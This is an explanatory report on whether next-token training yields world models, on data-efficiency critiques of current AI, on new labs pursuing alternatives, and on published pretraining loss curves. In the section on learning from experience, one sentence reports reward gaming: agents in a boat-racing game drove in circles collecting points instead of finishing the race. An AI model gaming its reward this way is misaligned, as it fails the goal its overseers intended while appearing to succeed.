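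They tested transformers on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NE, E". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random changes to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

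Vafa and colleagues used two tests to check whether the model had a consistent map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers scored this from 0 to 1. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's choice with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

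| Training routes | Consistency score | Valid trips without detours | With detours at 10% of turns | With detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

They also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's errors, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was not just making occasional mistakes while using a good map.

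Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and reached the opposite conclusion. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could tell from this activity whether the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn from the new location. They could also recover 89% of the street connections, and they found that the model represented the direction of the destination.

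Beckmann and colleagues think the model gives bad directions because it sometimes loses track of its location, even though its map is good. It stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. Late in a long trip, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current location weakens and a similar representation can replace it. The model then picks a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. When the researchers continuously strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the consistency score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

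This is a strong reply for the random-walk model but not for the others. In the models trained on shortest routes, with and without traffic, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues had found a similar contrast in Othello. The model trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on championship games failed them. (The championship set was also far smaller, with about 140,000 games.)

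The data seems to matter most. Someone who only takes the best route learns little about the side streets, which random walks would cover. Human text is probably more like championship play, since people seldom write down senseless moves, although there is vastly more human text and it covers far more situations. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in large language models. GPT-4 solved all their seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated different clues consistently when they left the same arrangements possible.

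The training objective also matters, because it directly rewards a next-token predictor for distinguishing two situations only if they call for different next tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces some of the Othello model's weaknesses to this. The model tends to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, even if they would lead to different games later. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes one remedy, training a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In their comparison, Beckmann and colleagues could recover 95% of street connections with this added objective and 82% without it.

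Next-token training can produce a world model that the network uses, but good predictions don't guarantee one. The Othello and Manhattan models are also very small, and their worlds have fixed rules. *From Tokens to States* cites evidence that a larger model, Llama 2, represents places and dates in an orderly way, but this is much less than a dependable model of how actions change the world.

### One skull, two networks

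A network might represent the right things and still organise them badly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network has separate mechanisms for what should be one idea, such as one way of adding in physics problems and another in calculus. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the trees behind it. The paper compares this to badly written software, full of copied code and special cases.

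Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network generated each picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. Users chose one or more parents from a set of 15 pictures, and the program made the next generation by randomly changing the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Nobody set a target, but over many generations one line of pictures led to a skull.

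Kumar and colleagues then rearranged the original network into regular layers and used gradient descent to train a second network of the same shape, starting from random parameters, to draw the same skull. The two networks' skulls look identical. To compare the networks internally, the researchers drew a picture of each neuron's activity across all the pixels.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and lasted to the end, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's layers were an irregular patchwork until the output, where symmetry first appeared. Changing one parameter in the bred network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink, while every single-parameter change in the trained network distorted the picture in a meaningless way.

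This could matter for creativity, because a network can more easily make a new face from an old one if it represents "mouth" and "symmetry" as things it can vary. It could also make later learning harder. If a model has separate mechanisms for arithmetic in different subjects, an improvement in one won't carry over to the rest. Kumar and colleagues expect the most damage at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is too little data to hide the gaps between mechanisms.

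They suspect the order of learning matters. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a face, so later features were built on that symmetry. Gradient descent instead trained a network to match the finished skull from the start. A language model is likewise trained on calculus and basic arithmetic at the same time, and may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method to reuse.

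The experiment doesn't prove that gradient descent is the cause. In earlier research, networks that evolved towards a fixed Picbreeder image, without people choosing along the way, became more bloated than the originals. This suggests that aiming at a single target may be the cause, whichever optimiser is used. The comparison also favours the bred network, since users could only keep breeding from pictures whose variations interested them, which rewards networks that change in orderly ways. The trained network had no such reward, because the loss would be the same for both networks.

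A single skull is also a poor substitute for a language model's training data. A network that draws only one picture loses nothing by learning its two sides separately, but one that had to draw a million skulls could use much less capacity by learning symmetry once, much as memorised sums give way to a general method in Gwern's account. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might have this effect, but did not test it. They present the image networks as a rough analogy for language models.

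There is some direct evidence from larger models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word. Researchers have also found that a model trained on Othello games keeps track of the board with many narrow rules, some of which apply only to particular squares.

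These examples show that a model can have a skill in one context and fail to use it in another. They are weaker evidence that fractured knowledge is the cause, because a handful of attempts can't rule out other explanations, such as how text is split into tokens. Overlap between representations inside a network also isn't always harmful. In the Manhattan model, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations, so when the model confused two of them, its next turn was often still legal.

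The hypothesis predicts that models will handle unfamiliar material poorly even when they do well on tests. The new mathematics of 2026 counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, because open problems are where Kumar and colleagues expected the most trouble. A milder version could still be true, since a model with badly organised knowledge might reach a proof through many attempts and careful checking, using much more computation than a better-organised one.

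## The case for learners that need less data

While Kumar and colleagues worry about how a network organises what it learns, other critics object to the amount of data it needs. They think the current method works only because developers supply enormous amounts of data, and that a system able to learn any job as a person does would have to learn differently.

### Two hundred million tokens against trillions

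In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimated how much more data frontier models learn from than people do. If a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, they take in about 200 million tokens over the roughly 100,000 waking hours before adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is 50,000 times the human figure at 10 trillion and a million times at 200 trillion. According to The Decoder, the start-up Flapping Airplanes gives a similar range, from 100,000 to a million times.

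Patel makes the same comparison for driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier life count as training. Transformer puts Waymo's total at over 200 million miles on real roads, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the real miles take about 6.7 million hours, which is about 330,000 times the teenager's practice but only 70 times the waking hours of a 16-year-old. For Waymo, Patel's factor of a thousand therefore depends on counting the simulated miles.

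The figure of 200 million covers only language. Patel estimates that including sight, hearing and the other senses would raise it to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which shrinks the gap to very roughly a thousandfold. People who are blind or deaf from an early age are as intelligent as anyone else. This shows that people can do without any one sense, but not that most of the extra data is unnecessary, because blind people still hear and touch things. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on Gwern's site, argues that most sensory input teaches little because it is predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen.

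The comparison with childhood also leaves out breadth. A frontier model learns something about nearly every subject, in many languages, which is more than any person knows. Patel replies that even one extra skill is expensive to add after pretraining. Companies hire lawyers to write realistic securities filings and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of such experts. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. Comparing the model with a student is better than comparing it with a child, because the model already has a general education. Still, developers buy as much data as they find profitable, which may be more than a model needs to become competent.

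Patel also notes that open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy a model's answers but not its training tricks, so Patel infers that data drives most of the progress. The inference is weak, because rivals can also read papers and rediscover the tricks.

In narrow tests, neural networks seem to learn roughly as well as people or animals. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites models that learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book, and an experiment that compared the vision of transformers with that of chicks raised in virtual reality. The essay treats the contradiction with pretraining, where networks need far more data than people do, as an open puzzle.

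### How much data can compute replace?

Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps today's models are just too small. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. But the Chinchilla formula limits how much data a larger model can save. In the refitted version, Chinchilla's penalty for size was 0.081 and its penalty for data was 0.075. With unlimited parameters the penalty for size would disappear, and the penalty for data could rise to 0.156 without making the total loss any worse. The amount of data needed would fall by a factor of

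(0.156 / 0.075)^(1/0.366) ≈ 7

so about 190 billion tokens would do the work of 1.4 trillion. Patel gets a factor of about 10 from the original constants. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve altogether.

That limit applies to ordinary training, in which the model sees each token about once. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for better training methods for when developers have far more compute than new text. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's figure for a whole childhood. Repeating the text helped a model with 300 million parameters at first, but after too many passes its loss on held-out text began to rise. Larger models had the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

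The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by shrinking every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, loss kept falling as the models grew. Kim and colleagues also trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. This probably helps because each model picks up different patterns.

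| Method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated loss with unlimited compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One ever larger model with strong weight decay | 3.43 | 31 |
| An ever larger group of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | 28 |
| The same group, with settings chosen for large groups | 3.27 | 26 |

Increasing both the size of the models and their number worked best. Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match this result, however much compute it used. They also trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight. It kept 83% of the improvement and takes less compute to run than the group. On mathematical web pages, a group of models trained on 4 billion tokens beat an ordinary model trained on all 73 billion.

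These savings came from simple, well-known techniques, so there may be more to find. But a factor of 5, or even the 17.5 that Kim and colleagues report for mathematics, closes little of a 50,000-fold gap. Chinchilla's perplexity was about 7, though on different text, so a perplexity of 26 is a poor result from a childhood's worth of language. The estimates were also extrapolated from small models.

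### What evolution supplied

Another reply is that evolution did the brain's pretraining. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has 100 trillion synapses. That leaves 0.00006 bits per synapse, which is too little to specify the strength of each connection, so a person must learn almost all of those strengths after conception.

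Evolution could still have produced a good way of learning. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, thinks the most important thing it produced was the brain's loss functions, meaning what the brain tries to get right as it learns. Babies minutes old, for example, prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. His view explains why people learn so quickly, but it also supports much of the critics' case, because if he is right, AI researchers still have to find a better learning method.

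Studying the brain has not given researchers a learning method that needs less data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that the biologically realistic learning rules proposed since 1949 do no better than backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients. The human brain also looks much like a scaled-up primate brain, with no obvious new mechanism. The essay guesses that brains are enormous networks that learn from a small amount of varied data in very large steps, so that they generalise well but memorise little, though it rates this idea as unlikely. Kim and colleagues' success with oversized models and strong weight decay fits part of the idea, but they did not test the large steps.

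### Models that stop learning

Developers normally fix a language model's parameters before they release it. The model then starts every conversation from the same state, unlike a new employee, who can make a mistake on Monday and avoid it on Tuesday. Silver and Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that little or nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, so the model can't adapt over months of work.

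The model can still learn from examples, corrections and documents in its prompt, which is known as in-context learning. This can be very quick, as the grammar-book experiment shows, and it may be enough for a job that fits into the prompt. But the model loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it as notes. Notes work well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that come from practice. They also pile up. At 2,000 words an hour, a working year of 2,000 hours comes to 4 million words, which the model would have to search or summarise whenever it needed them.

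Developers could instead keep running gradient descent on each day's work. But training only on new material tends to overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in old data reduces the forgetting but means each update takes more computation.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind until 2026, and Rich Sutton want agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman, because new theorems and inventions are not yet in the data. An agent that learned to reason from the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits. People gave up such theories by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think agents will have to test their own ideas the same way.

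Their agent would have one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations. Suppose a user wants to get fitter. A network would combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward. The agent would use a world model to predict how recommending a gym or a podcast would change those numbers, make the recommendation that looked better, and correct its predictions when the measurements came in. If the user was unhappy with the results, that feedback would change how the network calculated the reward. In ordinary training on human preferences, a person judges the advice before anyone has tried it, so the agent can't discover a good plan that that person would reject.

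The best evidence that systems can learn from less human data comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish without training on any human games.

However, these systems generated their own data rather than needing less of it than a language model does for the same skill. Generating data is easy when attempts take little time and compute and a computer can check the results. Evidence of whether a health assistant's advice worked may take weeks to arrive. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier game-playing agents never moved beyond simulations with one clear reward to the open-ended real world. Agents can also earn a measured reward without achieving the intended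 goal. In an early OpenAI experiment that Transformer describes, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has a stricter plan than AlphaProof's. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, summarises the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent would discover everything for itself, from basic movements to new science. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion and later hired six senior people, four of them from DeepMind. The company has no product yet, so the evidence for its approach still comes from Silver's earlier work.

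### Predicting meaning instead of pixels

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun left Meta to build world models. His alternative to predicting tokens is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published test of JEPA that LeCun worked on. The training program hides patches of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into lists of numbers that describe them, and another, the predictor, guesses the descriptions of the hidden patches. The loss is the difference between these guesses and the descriptions that a copy of the encoder produces from the whole video. A model that predicts pixels has to guess the position of every leaf on a tree, but JEPA can leave the leaves out of its descriptions and describe what it can predict, such as the path of a moving ball.

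If the encoder gave every patch the same description, the predictor would always be right without learning anything useful. To prevent this, the copy of the encoder that provides the correct descriptions has parameters that are a slowly changing average of the encoder's past parameters, and gradient descent never adjusts them directly.

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with a billion parameters on over a million hours of internet video. They then kept the encoder unchanged and trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm to predict how each movement would change the scene. To use the arm, they gave the system a picture of the goal. It chose the movement whose predicted outcome was closest to the goal, carried it out, and planned again. They tested the system alongside Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations, in two labs that did not appear in the training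 data.

| Task (20 attempts each) | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The V-JEPA 2 paper also reports tests of planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Choosing each movement took four minutes with Cosmos, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, and the robot using Cosmos never managed to pick up an object and place it.

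The system trained on only 62 hours of robot data, but also on a million hours of video, about ten times as long as an 18-year-old has been awake. It also needed pictures of the intermediate steps for the pick-and-place tasks, and the researchers had to try several camera positions before one worked. Its predictions got worse the further ahead they went because errors built up, which is the same problem LeCun criticizes in language models. It also improved with scale, gaining a point on average across six recognition tests from 11 times as many videos and another 1.5 points from a larger encoder. JEPA uses deep learning and gradient descent in a different way, but it still needs large amounts of data.

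Models that do generate video have since caught up on at least one of these points. Inc. Russia reports that Odyssey, whose Odyssey-3 model generates interactive worlds, trained controllers for several robot arms with a few dozen hours of demonstrations. The arms recovered from failed grasps, although the demonstrations contained none. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), another generative world model, is a transformer that also improves with more training compute. Learning from video seems to reduce the robot data needed, whether or not the model predicts pixels.

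LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). LeCun told Singapore EDB that the company's prototypes had "some level of common sense". In September, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that AMI Labs was still doing research and had announced no product plans or timetable.

### Back to research

Ilya Sutskever, who made the case for prediction as compression in 2023, now says that scaling alone no longer sets the field's direction. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field is now in "the age of research again, just with big computers". On this view, large further gains are still possible but will depend on new ideas, which he is pursuing at his company, Safe Superintelligence. Demis Hassabis gives about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas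 are still missing.

Flapping Airplanes is looking for such ideas by working on data efficiency directly. It is considering new loss functions and may replace gradient descent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the lab raised $1 billion in October 2026.

Neurosymbolic AI combines a language model with explicit concepts and rules that a program can change after training. Yuan Cao, a co-founder of Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a very dense net that always has some small holes. His company's system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar design, so the example doesn't show that the problem required a neurosymbolic system.

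| Company | Main idea | Money raised | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learn only from its own experience | $1.1 billion | No product; AlphaZero as a precedent |
| AMI Labs | Predict abstract descriptions | $1.03 billion | Prototypes; V-JEPA 2 as a precedent |
| Flapping Airplanes | New loss functions or optimisers | $1.18 billion | Still mainly research |
| Odyssey | Generate interactive worlds | $310 million in 2026 | Odyssey-3, in public preview |
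| Unreasonable Labs | Add symbolic reasoning to language models | $13.5 million | A few designs |

The three best-funded companies in the table have together raised about $3.3 billion. Anthropic spent nearly three times that on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. The three companies are also very young, so their lack of results and investors' enthusiasm are both weak evidence about whether their ideas are right.

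### Does inefficiency matter?

Lunt conceded that enough data could make up for inefficient learning, but doubted that this was practical. Patel explains that a person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would be old before finishing, but a company can train a model on all that code once and spread the cost over billions of conversations. For common tasks in programming, accounting or law, a model that learns thousands of times less efficiently than a person may therefore still be better and cheaper.

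This works less well when developers can't collect the data in advance, as with one company's undocumented software or a problem that arose this morning. Patel thinks even software engineers deal with such things every day. Asher Spector, a co-founder of Flapping Airplanes, goes further in Cadena 3's *Flapping Airplanes, la startup de IA, levanta $1.000 millones*, saying that a model a million times more data-efficient would probably be a million times easier to use in the economy. The number is rhetorical, but a model that learned a new job from a few days' experience wouldn't need hundreds of experts to prepare its training data.

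The large AI companies also want their models to automate AI research. If that works, these models could help to find a method that learns from less data than they do. According to Transformer, it is increasingly likely that language models will reach some form of general intelligence before a rival method catches up.

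## Whether pretraining loss is still falling

Pretraining loss has fallen over time at both OpenAI and Anthropic, though for long stretches it hardly moved. For about four years, companies treated the loss figures for the leading commercial models as trade secrets, so outsiders argued about scaling from product launches and rumours. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, its chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December.

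### OpenAI's figures

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes OpenAI's test text as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, held out from training. Pachocki chose this text because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its progress. He notes that it would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

| Model | Released | Loss per token | Perplexity |
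|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Internal model | unreleased | between 0.70 and 0.76 | 2.01 to 2.14 |

The first two losses come from Pachocki's article. The next three rows come from Kaplan's reply, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Pachocki gives 0.76 for an unnamed model that began producing major results in mathematics. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong infers from the chart's labels that it was GPT-6.2 Astra or a model with the same pretraining. The range for the internal model is also an inference, based on its loss being lower than Astra's and on Pachocki describing 0.68 to 0.70 as a level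 OpenAI has yet to reach.

In perplexity, OpenAI went from a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens to a choice among 2.1. Put another way, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. (This is the geometric mean, the kind of average that matches the loss.)

These losses are far below Chinchilla's 2.0, and even below the floors that researchers fitted to its training runs, but they were measured on code. Code is easier to predict than prose because so much of it consists of brackets, indentation and names that the programmer has already used. Nobody knows the floor for code, so these losses don't show that OpenAI broke through one.

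The loss fell much faster after February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's chart for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the change and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the first rate, but takes less than eleven months at the second.

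Even the slow rate overstates the fall in the middle of the period, because most of the early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The bend in the chart is clear, but the factor of seven is rough because the chart has only 13 models, few of them from after the bend.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's loss curve also falls over time and has a flat stretch. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss. Anthropic released them between June 2024 and February 2025, during OpenAI's long pause. Their scores on Anthropic's capability index still rose.

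The heights of the two companies' curves aren't comparable, because each company uses its own test text and its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a model's losses on a passage add up to 90 and the tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If another tokenizer cuts it into 110 tokens and the total stays the same, the loss per token is 0.82, although the model predicts the passage no better.

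Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte instead, calculated by converting the total loss to bits and dividing by the size of the raw file in bytes. If the passage in the example is 400 bytes, the result is 0.32 bits per byte with either tokenizer. This would account for differences between tokenizers, but the companies would still need to test on the same text.

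Microsoft has already tested its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission, and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so Mowshowitz considers the numbers directly comparable. Microsoft's score is modest evidence that the low losses of 2026 reflect better models, because Microsoft probably had less chance than OpenAI to tune its methods to OpenAI's test.

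### The slowdown people argued about

Bloomberg and The Information reported that several large training runs had disappointed their developers in late 2024, including those for OpenAI's Orion and for Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had promised for that year. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a year in which the leading companies had released surprisingly strong small models but no bigger ones that were dramatically better. Anthropic, for example, released the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small Haiku, but not Opus.

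At a conference that December, Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computers were improving but there was only one internet to train on. Sam Altman wrote that there was "no wall". The research firm SemiAnalysis also disputed the reports. It said that Opus had turned out well, and that Anthropic had used it to produce training data for Sonnet because selling such a large model made less sense.

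OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o. Many users found it a little more knowledgeable and pleasant to talk to, but had hoped for more at that price. Smaller reasoning models easily beat it at mathematics. OpenAI removed it from its API within five months. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released that August, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

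GPT-4.5 only partly supports the conclusion people drew from this sequence, that bigger models no longer predicted text much better. Its loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, a drop more than 40% as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Its loss was also lower than that of o3, which came out two months later. GPT-4.5 disappointed people even though it predicted text better than any model OpenAI had released before. The later models had higher loss because OpenAI had gone back to cheaper base models and was putting its effort into reasoning.

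The sceptics were therefore right that pretraining had stalled at OpenAI. The company's progress owed little to better pretraining for the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period that can fairly be called a plateau. Anyone who said in 2025 that base models were improving as quickly as ever was wrong about OpenAI. Raschka, who kept saying that year that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring", was closer, but he underestimated how little it had improved there.

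Sceptics mistook the pause for a limit. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) wrote on 27 February that traditional training "has hit some limits". The evidence was that reinforcement learning was involved in more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, up from less than a quarter six months before. This was good evidence of what developers were buying, but not that loss had stopped falling. Hooker also called scaling laws broken that February. Cotra and Denain put the start of the steep fall in the same month.

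A large training run can disappoint even if scaling hasn't reached a limit. Dwarkesh Patel's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* gives several examples from a conversation with someone in the field. Many large models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. If each expert chooses which tokens to process, how a token is processed can depend on later tokens. The model can use that information in training but not when it generates text, because the later tokens don't exist yet. Patel reports a rumour that this is why Meta's Llama 4 was underwhelming.

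Another example is a bug that slowed the early training of GPT-4. The program added up many small numbers in a format with few digits, so once the running total was large enough, each further addition was lost to rounding. These stories are second-hand. Patel's contact expected similar new problems at every new scale. If that is right, a smooth scaling law describes training runs in which everything works, and a company may need several attempts to achieve one.

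gw argues that this is roughly what happened at OpenAI. The company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and released two years of accumulated research at once. Pachocki likewise credits the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems helping with the work.

### Reasons to doubt the fall

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If it split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.96 with the new tokenizer. In that case, an uncorrected chart would hide some real progress during the supposed plateau.

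The 2026 drop in loss is much harder to explain by a change of tokenizer. To lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 without better predictions, OpenAI would have needed a tokenizer that produced about 18% more tokens from the same code. That would have made every model slower and more expensive to run, so OpenAI had a good reason not to do it.

OpenAI also admits that it has little held-out code to test on. This makes the average loss less certain, but probably not by enough to matter here. If the losses on individual tokens typically differ from their average by 1.5, the average would be uncertain by about 0.015 with 10,000 tokens and 0.0015 with a million. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because neighbouring tokens resemble each other. But all the models are tested on the same text, which cancels much of the error when comparing them. The gap of 0.002 between o1 and o3 may be noise, but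 a fall of 0.14 is too large for that.

Repeated use of the same test is more worrying. Pachocki says that many research teams have worked hard to lower this number. If they choose between training methods by testing them on one small body of code, some of their gains will be specific to that code. This overfitting to the test set can happen even if no model trains on the test.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* links to a post by Ord for the criticism that recent models train with more focus on code. Doubling the share of code in the training data should lower a model's loss on code, even if the model gets no better at predicting anything else. Raschka mentions that developers still have to work out the right amount of code.

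Ivanov checked whether the choice of text matters, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's base model on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all from after the models' training data ended, and corrected for their different tokenizers. Models with lower loss on one kind of text generally had lower loss on the others. Loss and release date together predicted a model's capability about as well when loss was measured on code instead of web text.

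This makes it less likely that Ord's explanation accounts for the whole fall. It could still do so for OpenAI, because none of the 19 base models were on OpenAI's chart, and OpenAI may have changed its data mixture more sharply in 2026 than other developers did. Pachocki thinks testing old and new models together on general text would be informative. If their losses on ordinary prose also bent downwards in early 2026, Ord's objection would be much weaker.

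### What a chart of dates can say about scaling laws

OpenAI plotted loss against dates, not compute. A flat line can therefore mean that more compute had stopped helping, that the company hadn't used more, or that it had learned to reach the same loss with less compute. OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be faster and cheaper than GPT-4, so matching GPT-4 at predicting code may count as progress.

GPT-4.5 comes closest to a test of the law, because OpenAI deliberately made it much larger. If it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as half a version number had usually meant, the compute exponent of 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla formula implies that it would remove about a third of the reducible loss. The irreducible loss must be below 0.76, since a later model reached that level, so at least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss was reducible. GPT-4.5's loss should therefore have been 0.86 or less, but it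 was 0.876.

On these assumptions, GPT-4.5 fell short of the trend, much as the reports about Orion had suggested. But the assumptions are uncertain, because the exponent comes from different text and the factor of ten is a guess. An uncorrected change of tokenizer could also account for the difference. Without OpenAI's compute figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-4.5 followed its scaling law.

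The same problem affects the steep fall. With the same exponent, one can work out how much more compute it would take to go from 0.90 to 0.76, but the answer depends almost entirely on where the floor is:

| Assumed floor for OpenAI's code | Compute needed to go from 0.90 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 times |
| 0.50 | 11 times |
| 0.60 | 34 times |
| 0.70 | 870 times |

The floor can't be zero, and Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know its true value. If it is around 0.50, the company needed only about as much extra compute as the next half-version would normally bring, which would be ordinary scaling resumed after a delay. If it is 0.70, more compute can't have been the main cause. OpenAI must then have found far better ways to train, and the old scaling law would have been a poor guide to what the company could achieve.

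The series counts against one explanation of the plateau, that GPT-4 had already learned nearly everything predictable in its test text. Later models lowered the loss by at least another 0.15. Loss should also get harder to lower as it nears its floor, so an accelerating fall suggests either that the floor is still some way off or that OpenAI increased its effort enormously.

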